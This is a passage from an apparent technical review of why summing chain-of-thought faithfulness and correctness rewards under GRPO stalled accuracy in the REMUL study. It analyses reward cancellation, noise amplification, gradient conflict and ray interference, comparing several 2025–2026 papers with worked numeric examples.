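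A reward on reasoning that ignores the answer can therefore improve accuracy as much as a correctness reward does. But this result concerns the structure of the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues say their checks can't establish whether a chain of thought is faithful.

### The results side by side

The table compares joint training with correctness-only training of the same model. "Weight" is the maximum reasoning reward divided by the maximum correctness reward. The three figures in a cell are for the untrained model, the correctness-only model and the joint model, in that order.

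| Study and model | Reasoning reward | Weight | Accuracy | Reasoning measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Listeners reach the same answer | 3 as printed, 1 as described | 51.3, 54.0, 49.8 | Truncation AOC: 0.429, 0.389, 0.428 |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Sufficiency or causal importance | 1 | Joint equals correctness-only | Both measures higher with joint |
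| *GRACE*, Qwen3-1.7B | Share of supported steps | 1 | 34.2, 46.3, 48.1 | 67.7, 63.6, 74.6 |
| *GRACE*, Qwen3-4B | Same | 1 | 59.3, 62.0, 63.8 | 77.3, 77.7, 78.7 |
| *GRACE*, Qwen3-8B | Same | 1 | 61.5, 66.9, 68.7 | 78.3, 76.1, 79.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, delayed | Use of evidence | 0.05 | –, 43.1, 44.7 | –, 60.8, 69.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, from the start | Same | 0.05 | –, 43.1, 43.3 | –, 60.8, 76.6 |
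| Ma and colleagues, 32B grader | Correct judgement of support | 0.5 | Correctness-only below the supervised start on both measures, joint above it on one | Not measured for the grader's own reasoning |

*GRACE*'s accuracy figures here are averages over its two kinds of question, and its reasoning figures come from the Qwen judge.

REMUL's reasoning results resemble those of *GRACE*'s larger models. REMUL's joint model relied on its reasoning more than the correctness-only model did, but no more than the untrained model. In *GRACE*, the joint 8B model was only 0.8 points more faithful than the untrained one, and much of its lead over the correctness-only model came from that model becoming less faithful during training. If REMUL had compared its joint model only with the correctness-only one, the joint reward would have looked like a modest success on this measure.

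The results disagree mainly on accuracy. REMUL's joint model lost the whole accuracy gain from correctness training, while the joint models in *GRACE*, VERITAS and the causal-importance study kept it.

### Which differences could explain this?

In REMUL and the other three experiments, a rollout can earn the faithfulness reward with a wrong answer, so this doesn't explain why REMUL's results differ. Yu, Chen and colleagues prevent it by ranking only the correct rollouts on their causal score, and Zhao and colleagues also tie their consistency reward to correctness, but evidently correctness can rise without such a rule. Coarse scoring doesn't explain the difference either, since REMUL's listener score has ten levels, while the sufficiency score is all or nothing and caused no lasting harm.

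Errors in the faithfulness score are a less likely cause of the stall than they might seem. VERITAS used an accurate judge, which agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. But the kind of checking model GRACE used scored only about 69 out of 100 on a test of deliberately difficult cases, and training with it still improved accuracy. REMUL's listeners could be noisier, since a good chain of thought loses points whenever a listener makes its own mistake. Nobody has varied the amount of noise while keeping everything else fixed.

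**Weight** is a stronger candidate if REMUL's code followed its printed formula, because its weight of 3 would then be far above any other in the table. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they raised either faithfulness weight above 0.05, which is direct evidence that weight matters. Yet Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues saw no lasting loss of accuracy at a weight twenty times as large.

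Part of the reason may be that a weight caps the size of a reward but doesn't determine how much the reward varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four rollouts have 70%, 75%, 75% and 80% of their steps supported, and only one reaches the right answer. At equal weight, their faithfulness rewards differ by at most 0.1, while their correctness rewards differ by 1. With the same weight, the faithfulness term could dominate in another task where its scores range from 0 to 1. The studies don't publish the spread of scores within groups, which would settle whether this explanation is right.

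If REMUL gave its two terms equal ranges, as its description implies, weight explains much less of the stall, because *GRACE* and the causal-importance study also used equal weights and their models kept learning.

REMUL may have stopped training during a slow start that would later have ended. Its short runs used about 18,750 rollouts each. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used batches of 128 and eight rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each REMUL run had about as many rollouts as 18 of their updates, and their joint model was still behind at update 30.

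The training budget alone can't explain the stall, because REMUL's correctness-only run improved on the same budget. *GRACE* found no slow start, so the delay may depend on which faithfulness reward is used.

Whether the two rewards favour the same behaviour could matter as much as their size. When the answer is in the documents, checking each step against them is a good way to find it, so a reward for supported steps may act as partial credit for correct work. REMUL's training questions have no documents to check, and training on its faithfulness reward alone reduced accuracy. This difference would explain the results of *GRACE* and VERITAS well. It explains the causal-importance study less well, because that study used puzzles and measured something much closer to REMUL's idea of faithfulness. A faithfulness-only run in each of these experiments would show whether the reward helps or harms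 accuracy by itself.

It is harder to tell whether the starting model matters. REMUL began with two 14B models that already reasoned at length, whereas the causal-importance study and VERITAS began with models that had much more to learn, including how to use the search engine in VERITAS. *GRACE*'s Qwen3 models belong to the same family as one of REMUL's, and its 8B model trained on the joint reward without trouble. That makes a general problem with capable reasoning models less likely, but an 8B model answering document questions is still quite different from a 14B model solving logic puzzles.

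Comparing papers isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because REMUL differs from every successful experiment in its reward, tasks and training budget at once, and from VERITAS in its algorithm as well. The comparison does show that adding faithfulness and correctness rewards can work, but not whether REMUL's stall came from the listener reward itself or from settings that another run could change.

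### Why successes may be overrepresented

Researchers who propose a new reward have an incentive to publish the version that works. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried several weights and reported the best, and Zhou and colleagues tuned both the weights and the schedule. Sivakumaran and colleagues reported only one weight. The table therefore compares tuned settings with one that may have been a first attempt.

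The incentive was the opposite for REMUL, which presents its joint run as a reason to train correctness separately. A better-tuned joint run would have weakened the case for the paper's proposed method. This doesn't imply bad faith, but nobody on the project had much reason to tune the summed reward until it worked.

Papers do report failures, usually as side results. *Why2Speak* reported that its faithfulness bonus failed, and VERITAS cites the trouble with immediate joint training as the motivation for a schedule. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is unusual in describing settings that went badly. It combined rewards for correctness, well-formed reasoning structure and length, and the best result required all three. As one weight increased from 0.5 to 2.0, the paper's description of the reward changed from collapsing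 to fluctuating or severely unstable, but the final score stayed between 0.690 and 0.696.

Those are structure and length rewards, so they don't show what a faithfulness reward would do. They do show that a model can turn out well even when its reward curve looks bad. In REMUL, accuracy on new questions was also disappointing, which makes its flat curve harder to dismiss. Many teams probably abandon a run when the reward curve looks bad, without reporting it. The number of published successes is therefore a poor guide to how often adding the two rewards together works.

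## How can two reward terms cancel inside a single update?

When the correctness and faithfulness rewards are added together, GRPO computes advantages from the sum alone. An update therefore improves correctness only to the extent that the sum correlates with correctness across the rollouts in a group, and the faithfulness reward can weaken that correlation.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strong the link is. Their result uses covariance, which is positive if rollouts that score high on one reward tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For any reward *i* in the sum:

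> correlation of *i* with the advantage = (variance of *i* + covariance of *i* with the other rewards) / (standard deviation of *i* × standard deviation of the total)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number leave correlations unchanged, so a reward correlates with the advantage exactly as it correlates with the total.
2. The total consists of reward *i* plus the others. The covariance of *i* with the total is therefore its own variance plus its covariance with the others.
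3. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation.

The formula follows from algebra, so it applies to faithfulness rewards as much as to the translation rewards that Ichihara and colleagues studied. They state it for an infinitely large group, but it also holds for a finite group when the variances and covariances are computed from that group. These values change from one group to the next.

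The correlation also gives a rough estimate of how fast accuracy improves. If a small update changes the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage, average correctness on that question changes in proportion to the covariance between correctness and the advantage. This covariance is the standard deviation of correctness times the correlation above. In correctness-only training, the correlation is 1. In joint training, a correlation of 0.5 means half the progress per update, zero means none, and a negative value means accuracy falls. The estimate is only rough because it ignores what the model learns on one question and carries over to another.

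### How much slowing to expect without any conflict

If two rewards have equal variance and are uncorrelated, their total has twice the variance of either one. Its standard deviation is therefore √2 times as large, and each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With three such rewards, the correlation is 0.58.

Some slowing is therefore normal even if the two rewards are unrelated. By this arithmetic, REMUL's 59 joint updates would improve correctness about as much as 42 correctness-only updates. The correctness curve should still rise, but more slowly.

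Each reward's correlation with the advantage changes when one reward varies more than the other. The table applies the formula to a correctness reward and a faithfulness reward. Each cell lists the correlation for correctness first, then the one for faithfulness.

| Spread of faithfulness scores | Rewards correlate at +0.5 | No correlation | Rewards correlate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as correctness | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 |
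| Twice as large | 0.76, 0.94 | 0.45, 0.89 | 0, 0.87 |
| Three times as large | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.32, 0.95 | −0.19, 0.94 |

In REMUL's curves, faithfulness rises more slowly and correctness stagnates, which looks most like the cell with 0 and 0.87. But the cell with 0.32 would be hard to tell apart from it in a short run. Even though the rewards in that cell don't conflict, 59 updates would be worth only about 19 for correctness.

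A reward's correlation with the combined reward reaches zero when its covariance with the other rewards equals minus its own variance. With two rewards, only the one with the smaller spread can lose its whole signal while the other keeps some. If the spreads are equal, a signal disappears only when the two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated, and then both signals disappear.

An update favours correctness if the right rollouts in a group have a higher average total reward than the wrong ones. When the correctness reward is a fixed amount per right answer, it puts the right rollouts ahead by that amount. If the wrong rollouts' average faithfulness reward is higher by the same amount, the average totals are equal and the update does not favour correctness.

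Under REMUL's printed formula, a correct answer earns a reward of 3, so the update stops favoring correctness when wrong rollouts average three more listener matches, out of nine, than right ones. If the code scaled the matches down so that both terms ran from 0 to 3, wrong rollouts would need a lead of all nine matches, which is practically impossible. Whether cancellation could explain the stall therefore depends on which scaling REMUL used, and that is uncertain.

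### A group of five in which nothing is left

Here is an invented group of five rollouts, the number REMUL used, with the printed weights:

| Rollout | Answer | Correctness payment | Listener matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | Right | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Rewarding only correctness would give each right rollout an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Rewarding only listener matches would give a signal just as clear but exactly opposite, with −1.22 for each right rollout and 0.82 for each wrong one. When the two rewards are added, every rollout totals 8, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

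These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not report within-group correlations, so readers can't tell from their paper whether such groups were common, rare or absent.

Faithfulness did not stall, as it would have if every group had looked like this. The curves are more consistent with a group where only the push toward correctness cancels out. With the same answers but match counts of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the totals are 7, 9, 7, 8 and 9, and the advantages are −1.12, 1.12, −1.12, 0 and 1.12. The average advantage is zero for both right and wrong rollouts, so the update does not favor correct answers, but faithfulness still correlates with the advantage at 0.52.

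In that group, the first rollout has the right answer but an advantage of −1.12, so the update makes a correct response less likely. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDEPO* that the same thing can happen in theorem proving, where a program checks each proof and developers may also want to reward qualities such as brevity. They say many developers of theorem provers avoid the problem by rewarding only correctness.

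Now go back to the first group and suppose that one listener, at one of the three cuts, disagrees with rollout 5. Its match count drops from 8 to 7, and the totals become 8, 8, 8, 8 and 7. The mean is 7.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are:

> 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −2

A single disagreement has changed the update from zero to full size. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group sum to the number of rollouts whenever the total rewards vary at all, so this group carries as much weight as one in which the two reward terms agree.

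The direction of that update is close to arbitrary. It slightly favours right answers because the rollout that lost a match had a wrong answer. If rollout 1 had lost the match instead, the update would have favoured wrong answers. The listeners sample their continuations randomly, at temperatures of 0.9 to 1.1, so the same chain of thought could easily get eight matches on one attempt and seven on the next.

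*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this amplification in general terms. If a reward is a true value plus noise, and the true values in a group are close together, the division magnifies the noise to the size of a real difference. Removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, where all the variation is real.

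*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) offers a closer parallel to REMUL's listeners. It trains models to recommend items and averages the votes of several human responders. Among groups of eight whose 0-or-1 rewards vary, the standard deviation differs by a factor of at most 1.51. With averaged votes, an answer with one vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as an answer with all 40. By the same arithmetic, a group with 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8 matches gets the same advantages as a group with 9, 9, 9, 9 and 0.

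It is less clear how much harm this amplification does. One run in the recommendation experiments diverged after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and a control on list length, trained normally. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* therefore presents the amplification as a worst case. Neither of these papers tested a faithfulness reward.

### Where such groups could come from

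Correctness loses its signal only if the listeners agree with wrong rollouts more often than with right ones. This could happen on hard questions where an easy mistake leads to a particular wrong answer. A rollout that makes that mistake gets matches from listeners that make it too. A rollout that avoids it halfway through may get fewer matches, because a listener that sees only the first quarter of the text can still make it.

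Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On questions with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed substantially more often, especially when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

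In REMUL, one listener is always the model that training started from, so it is likely to share mistakes with the model being trained. Two of the five training tasks use yes-or-no questions, one about whether a series of steps leads back to the start and the other about whether a sentence about sports is plausible. If two models both get one of these questions wrong, their answers must match.

The two rewards don't cancel just because listeners make the same mistakes as the rollouts. Listeners also give the same right answers, and on most questions that should matter more. If the listeners ignore the chain of thought on a yes-or-no question and give the right answer with probability *c*, right rollouts average 9*c* matches and wrong ones average 9(1 − *c*). Wrong rollouts lead by at least three matches only if *c* is one third or lower, which is clearly worse than guessing. If *c* is above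 one half, right rollouts average more matches and the two rewards reinforce each other.

Real listeners do use the text, which complicates the calculation. If they followed every chain of thought to its conclusion, all the rollouts would get nine matches, so correct and incorrect ones would score the same. Either way, cancellation seems confined to questions that mislead most of the models involved. To flatten the correctness curve over a whole run, those questions would have to offset the gains from all the ordinary ones. That could happen with a small and slightly tricky training set, but it seems unlikely.

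Easy questions can weaken correctness without any disagreement between the rewards. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts in a group get the same correctness score is, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) puts it:

> *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

At a 90% success rate, the chance that every rollout is correct is 59% with five rollouts and 19% with 16. So in a batch of 64 questions at that success rate, about 38 of REMUL's five-rollout groups would carry no information about correctness. Very hard questions have the same effect, because every rollout is wrong.

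In correctness-only training, a group of answers to the same problem gives no reward signal if the answers are all correct or all wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the update.

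In joint training, the listener matches can still rank the rollouts in groups where correctness cannot, and the update from those groups then follows the matches alone, at full strength. In the example batch, correctness would influence 26 groups, while matches could influence all 64. The joint run keeps all the correctness signal that the correctness-only run had, but mixes it with updates from up to 38 more groups that reflect only the matches. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust for the size of the gradient, so the extra groups can reduce correctness's share of each step.

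This would slow improvement in correctness more than in faithfulness, as in REMUL's curves, and it doesn't require tempting wrong answers. Measuring the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, as defined in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), would help test this explanation, but Sivakumaran and colleagues don't report that share for either reward.

### How often rewards conflict in practice

The available measurements are for other combinations of rewards. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scaled each reward separately within each group of rollouts and counted the rollouts with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. They found such conflicts with every model and task they plotted. When they trained models to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and longer reasoning, the conflicts occurred mainly at the start for some models and lasted longer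 or peaked later for others. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the conflicts persisted throughout training.

Opposite signs don't have to mean that much is lost. To measure the loss, Liu, Liu and colleagues use a ratio:

> surviving signal = size of the summed advantages / sum of their individual sizes

The score is 1 if the rewards agree on a rollout and 0 if they cancel completely. A rollout with advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 scores 0.5, because the advantages sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 2. In the first group of five above, every rollout scores 0.

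Small groups also make conflict look more definite than it is. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, took fixed rollouts from a tool-calling task and enlarged the group around them from 4 to 64. This switched 16% of the rollouts between conflicting and not conflicting with two rewards, and 27% with three. Replacing the other members of a group of four changed the classification in 9% of cases with two rewards and 16% with three. Some of the conflict in a group of five therefore depends on which other rollouts the model happened to produce.

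They also found that 88% of conflicting rollouts in the two-reward setting were clearly better or worse than at least one other rollout in their group. One rollout is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on both rewards and better on at least one. In the invented group with match counts of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the second rollout is clearly better than the first because both are right and the second has more matches. Complete cancellation, where every right rollout ties with every wrong one, is an extreme case.

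In the one direct measurement of correlation, Ichihara and colleagues tracked two translation rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, while training a model on both. The rewards were negatively correlated, but the correlation stayed far from −1 and weakened over time. Listener matches could behave differently, but this result and the earlier evidence make partial interference a better first guess than exact cancellation.

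### What else the single number loses

Even without conflict, different results can produce the same update. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two rollouts and two rewards that each pay 0 or 1. Suppose the first rollout earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Totals of 1 and 2 lead to the same pair again. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by *n* − 1. The version in the group of five would give −1 and 1.)

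Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that earning both rewards should produce a stronger update than earning one. Scaling each reward separately would do this, giving ±1.41 for both rewards and ±0.71 for one. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, giving ±1 and ±0.5, but in larger groups it distinguishes only slightly more reward combinations than ordinary GRPO does.

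Some of this loss also occurs with a single reward, because GRPO discards the reward's overall scale. With joint rewards, the sum also hides which reward a rollout earned. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for continuous scores too, in its case for image captions. If the other rollouts stay fixed, all combinations of scores with the same total get the same advantage. In REMUL's printed formula, a right answer with four matches and a wrong answer with seven both total 7, so GRPO treats them alike.

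Adding two reward terms arguably implies that they can cancel. A developer who sets a reward of 3 for a right answer treats it as worth three matches. If the developer intends that ratio, nothing has gone wrong, but few developers would accept the tradeoff if asked directly.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't help in every such group. *GDPO* gives the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that all the totals are 1, and states that separate scaling would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every rollout. The same happens in any group where the two rewards add up to the same total for every rollout and have equal weights after scaling, including the first group of five.

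The last loss comes from the standard deviation that the two rewards share. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from a standard identity. For two rewards:

> variance of the total = variance of the first + variance of the second + 2 × their covariance

With more rewards, the sum includes every variance and every pairwise covariance, so a reward on a large scale can account for almost all of it. In an example with four rollouts and three rewards, the first two rewards are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to them. But the third reward's variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total.

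Under REMUL's printed weights, a right answer earns three points. In a group with two right answers out of five, a correctness-only reward separates right from wrong by 2.04 units of advantage. Adding match counts with a standard deviation of 4 and no correlation with correctness raises the standard deviation of the total reward from 1.47 to 4.26, which reduces that separation to 0.70. The formula in *MO-GRPO* describes the same loss, since 0.70 / 2.04 equals the correlation of correctness with the advantage, about 0.34.

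Every rollout in a group has the same denominator, so the denominator affects how much the group counts relative to other groups but not the balance between the two rewards within it. Negative covariance between the rewards makes the denominator smaller and the advantages larger. Hu and colleagues regard this as a useful way for updates to adapt to the relationship between the rewards.

The benefit is hard to see in the near-tie with one dissenting listener. The standard deviation of the total is 0.4, but it would have been 2.0 without the negative covariance, so the remaining one-point difference counts five times as much. This amplification is greatest in groups where the rewards cancel most completely, and the difference that remains there may be little more than one listener's random mistake.

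## Why might the two rewards favour different reasoning?

A correctness reward and a listener reward can encourage different ways of writing. If they do, training on their sum pushes the model to learn two styles at once.

### What each reward pays for

REMUL's listeners see the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines in a chain of thought. Suppose they adopt any conclusion they can see, and otherwise match the model's answer a third of the time. A chain of thought that states its conclusion after 20% of its lines then gets all nine possible matches. If the conclusion comes after 60%, it gets five on average, and after 80%, only three. The one-third is invented, but an early conclusion gets more matches whenever listeners are more likely to match the model's answer if they can see the conclusion.

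Rollouts that correct a mistake late do worst. A rollout might make a mistake early, follow it for most of its length, catch it at the 80% mark and end on the right answer. Listeners that continue shortened versions of this rollout will probably repeat the mistake, so the rollout gets no matches and totals 3 under the printed joint formula. It would have totalled 9 if the model had never caught the mistake. If the code gave the two terms equal ranges, both versions would total 3, so the model would gain nothing by catching the mistake.

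A correctness reward ignores style, so training reinforces anything that makes a right answer more likely, including long searches and changes of mind.

One experiment suggests that revisiting earlier steps can help. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a correctness reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. Half of the prompts included the opening of a worked solution. When the instructions forbade the model to repeat or refer to that opening, it solved more problems when given the opening but fewer when not given it. Qu and colleagues think that revisiting the given steps helps the model connect them to points it could have reached unaided. The instructions banned only references to the given text, so the experiment doesn't test backtracking in general.

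Longer reasoning isn't always better, even for correctness. *OrderGrad* (2026) points out that models tend to write too much when their answer is wrong.

### What the length and readability figures show

Sivakumaran and colleagues compared the reasoning of the untrained Qwen3-14B with that of their final model, which had listener training and then separate training for correctness. They counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" as signs of backtracking.

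| | BBEH | ZebraLogicBench | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length | −5.9% | −0.8% | +2.6% | −8.0% |
| Backtracking phrases, untrained | 4.37 | 4.76 | 4.02 | 3.79 |
| Backtracking phrases, final model | 3.70 | 4.57 | 3.78 | 3.18 |

Backtracking fell on all four benchmarks, by about 10% on average. Shorter text explains only part of this, because the number of backtracking phrases per token also fell on each benchmark, by 3% to 10%. The paper's text lists BBEH and ZebraLogicBench as having the largest drops, but its table shows that ZebraLogicBench had the smallest. The phrases counted as backtracking include "Maybe", which can express doubt without changing direction.

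Given the first half of the new model's reasoning, the listeners also wrote shorter continuations, with about 8% fewer tokens on average than before. This would be expected if the conclusion had become visible earlier. But the change ranged from −27% to +25% across models and benchmarks, and the continuations became longer in four of the twelve comparisons.

The position of each cut depends on the length of the text, so a model could also earn matches by answering early and then padding the text until all three cuts come after the answer. The lengths show little sign of such padding.

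These figures fit the idea that a listener reward favours direct reasoning, but they can't confirm it. The later correctness stage could have caused some of the change, and Sivakumaran and colleagues give no counts for the models trained only on listener matches, only on correctness, or on the sum of the two.

The evidence that correctness training makes reasoning harder to read is better. Readability fell on all four benchmarks after correctness-only training and rose on all four after listener-only training. The DeepSeek-R1 team's extra reward for keeping to one language also suggests this effect. *MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes longer chains of thought as the typical result of reinforcement learning for reasoning. None of this shows that correctness training increased backtracking in REMUL, which is the comparison the explanation most needs.

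### How two rewards can pull the same parameters apart

Even if the two rewards depend on different habits, a model has only one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Each reward has a gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that would raise that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if their cosine is negative:

> cosine = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

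The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A cosine of 1 means that the two rewards push the model in the same direction, 0 means that training on one does not affect the other to a first approximation, and −1 means that they push the model in exactly opposite directions.

Score cancellation happens among rollouts for one question, but gradients can also conflict across questions, because a correctness gradient from one question and a faithfulness gradient from another change the same parameters.

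A hypothetical model has two parameters. Increasing the first makes it backtrack more, and increasing the second makes it state its intermediate results more clearly. If the correctness gradient is (2, 1) and the faithfulness gradient is (−3, 1), both rewards favour clearer statements, but the correctness reward favours more backtracking and the faithfulness reward favours less. The gradients' dot product is −6 + 1 = −5, and their cosine is about −0.71.

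For a small step, the dot product of the step with a reward's gradient gives the change in that reward, up to a constant:

| Update | Step | Change in correctness | Change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 |
| Faithfulness only | (−3, 1) | −5 | 10 |
| Plain sum | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 |
| Surgery on both gradients | (−0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Surgery on faithfulness only | (1, 3) | 5 | 0 |

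With the plain sum, correctness stalls and faithfulness improves half as fast as it would alone. I chose the numbers to reproduce the pattern in REMUL's curves, so they show only that gradient conflict could have caused it.

The last two rows use gradient surgery, or PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced. If the cosine is negative, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

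> new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / squared length of g₂) × g₂

In the example, surgery changes the correctness gradient to (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−3, 1) = (0.5, 1.5), which has a dot product of zero with the original faithfulness gradient. The same rule changes the faithfulness gradient to (−1, 2). The sum of the two new gradients improves both rewards. If the developer cares more about correctness, surgery can alter only the faithfulness gradient, but in this example faithfulness then stalls instead of correctness.

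Surgery takes a longer step in the table than the plain sum does, and if the steps were equal in length, surgery would improve faithfulness more slowly. The plain sum is also the direction that increases the total reward fastest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues accordingly say that conflict between gradients does no harm on its own. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the reward surface curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant goal less than expected from its gradient, and hurts the other goal more than expected.

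Surgery also has limits. If the gradients are exactly opposite, it removes both and training stops. It changes almost nothing if the cosine between them is near zero. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) describes such a case in a model that both interprets and generates images, where surgery left one gradient larger than the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that the method has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove where training will end up.

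### Do language models trained on several rewards show gradient conflict?

In the closest test, Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use online tools, with one reward for its tool calls and another for its reasoning. The reasoning reward was based on the share of words that matched keywords in the request and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, so it measured relevance and coherence rather than faithfulness. The cosine between the two rewards' gradients stayed close to zero and occasionally fell below it, which indicates conflict.

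They tested surgery along with masking, which applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns. Of 95 tasks, the model completed 15 before training, 21 with masking alone, 23 without masking and 25 with both masking and surgery. They trained each version only once, and by the usual formula, two equally good versions would typically differ by about six tasks by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether surgery helped.

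In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be helpful and harmless, with three runs per method. The two rewards' gradients agreed through most of training. In the plain-sum runs they never conflicted, and adding gradient surgery changed the helpfulness score only from 5.19 to 5.21, well within the variation between runs. A rule that reduced the larger gradient's dominance when the two agreed raised the score to 5.56. For this pair of rewards, the difference in gradient size was a bigger problem than conflict in direction.

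Other training set-ups do have persistent conflict. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one model learns both to select the relevant parts of a database and to write the query. The gradients for these two roles often conflicted throughout training, and the paper reports that adding them can weaken both abilities. By contrast, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little conflict between correct and incorrect rollouts under a single correctness reward.

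None of these experiments pairs correctness with faithfulness, and no study of that pair seems to report the angle between the two gradients. Because the results differ so much from one pair to another, gradient conflict is a possible but unproven cause of REMUL's stall.

### How progress on one goal can starve another

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. If one reward changes what the model writes, it can change how much the model can learn from the other reward. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this can turn a mild conflict into a long plateau.

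Their simplest example has two situations with two possible actions each, and a different action is right in each situation. Part of the model is shared, so making one action more likely in the first situation also makes it more likely in the second, where it is wrong. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each situation, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The two probabilities then change at these speeds:

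> speed of J₁ = 2a² − ab
>
> speed of J₂ = 2b² − ab

The first term is what the model learns from that situation, and the second is the damage from the other situation. The cosine between the gradients is always −0.5. Learning is slow when J is near zero, because the model rarely tries the right action and so rarely gets a reward for it.

If J₁ starts at 0.5 and J₂ at 0.1, their initial speeds are about 0.10 and −0.006, so the first skill improves while the second gets worse. Once the model has mastered the first skill, a is close to zero and the second skill can recover at a speed of about 2b². That speed is about 0.016 if J₂ is still 0.1, but about 0.0002 if J₂ has fallen to 0.01. Recovery is then about 80 times slower, and the learning curve looks flat.

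Schaul and colleagues found that either of two changes removes the plateaus. One is to use a separate network for each of the two situations, so that the skills no longer interfere. The other is to use supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right action even if the model would never have tried it.

Problems can compete in a similar way during language-model training. Qu and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones and found that performance on the hard ones levelled off lower than when they trained on hard problems alone. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 updates the models could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training. Both studies used only a correctness reward, so neither tested competition between rewards.

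In REMUL, listener training might make the model commit early, so it searches less and finds fewer right answers to learn from. If so, correctness might recover once the listener reward levelled off, perhaps well after the 59 updates in REMUL's run.

The curves count against the starvation explanation. Correctness stagnated in the joint run but did not collapse, so right answers stayed about as common as they were at the start, when the correctness-only run was able to learn from them. Starvation could still explain the stall if gains on easy questions offset losses on hard ones, but Sivakumaran and colleagues don't break the curve down by difficulty.

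### Is it a real trade-off or a failure of training?

Two goals trade off when every achievable model that does better on one does worse on the other. In an optimisation failure, a better model is achievable but training doesn't find it. A stalled training curve looks the same in both cases. Du and colleagues describe the problem with their own two rewards as a failure of joint learning rather than an incompatibility between reasoning and tool use.

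A second experiment by Fang and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.6% | 3,165 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

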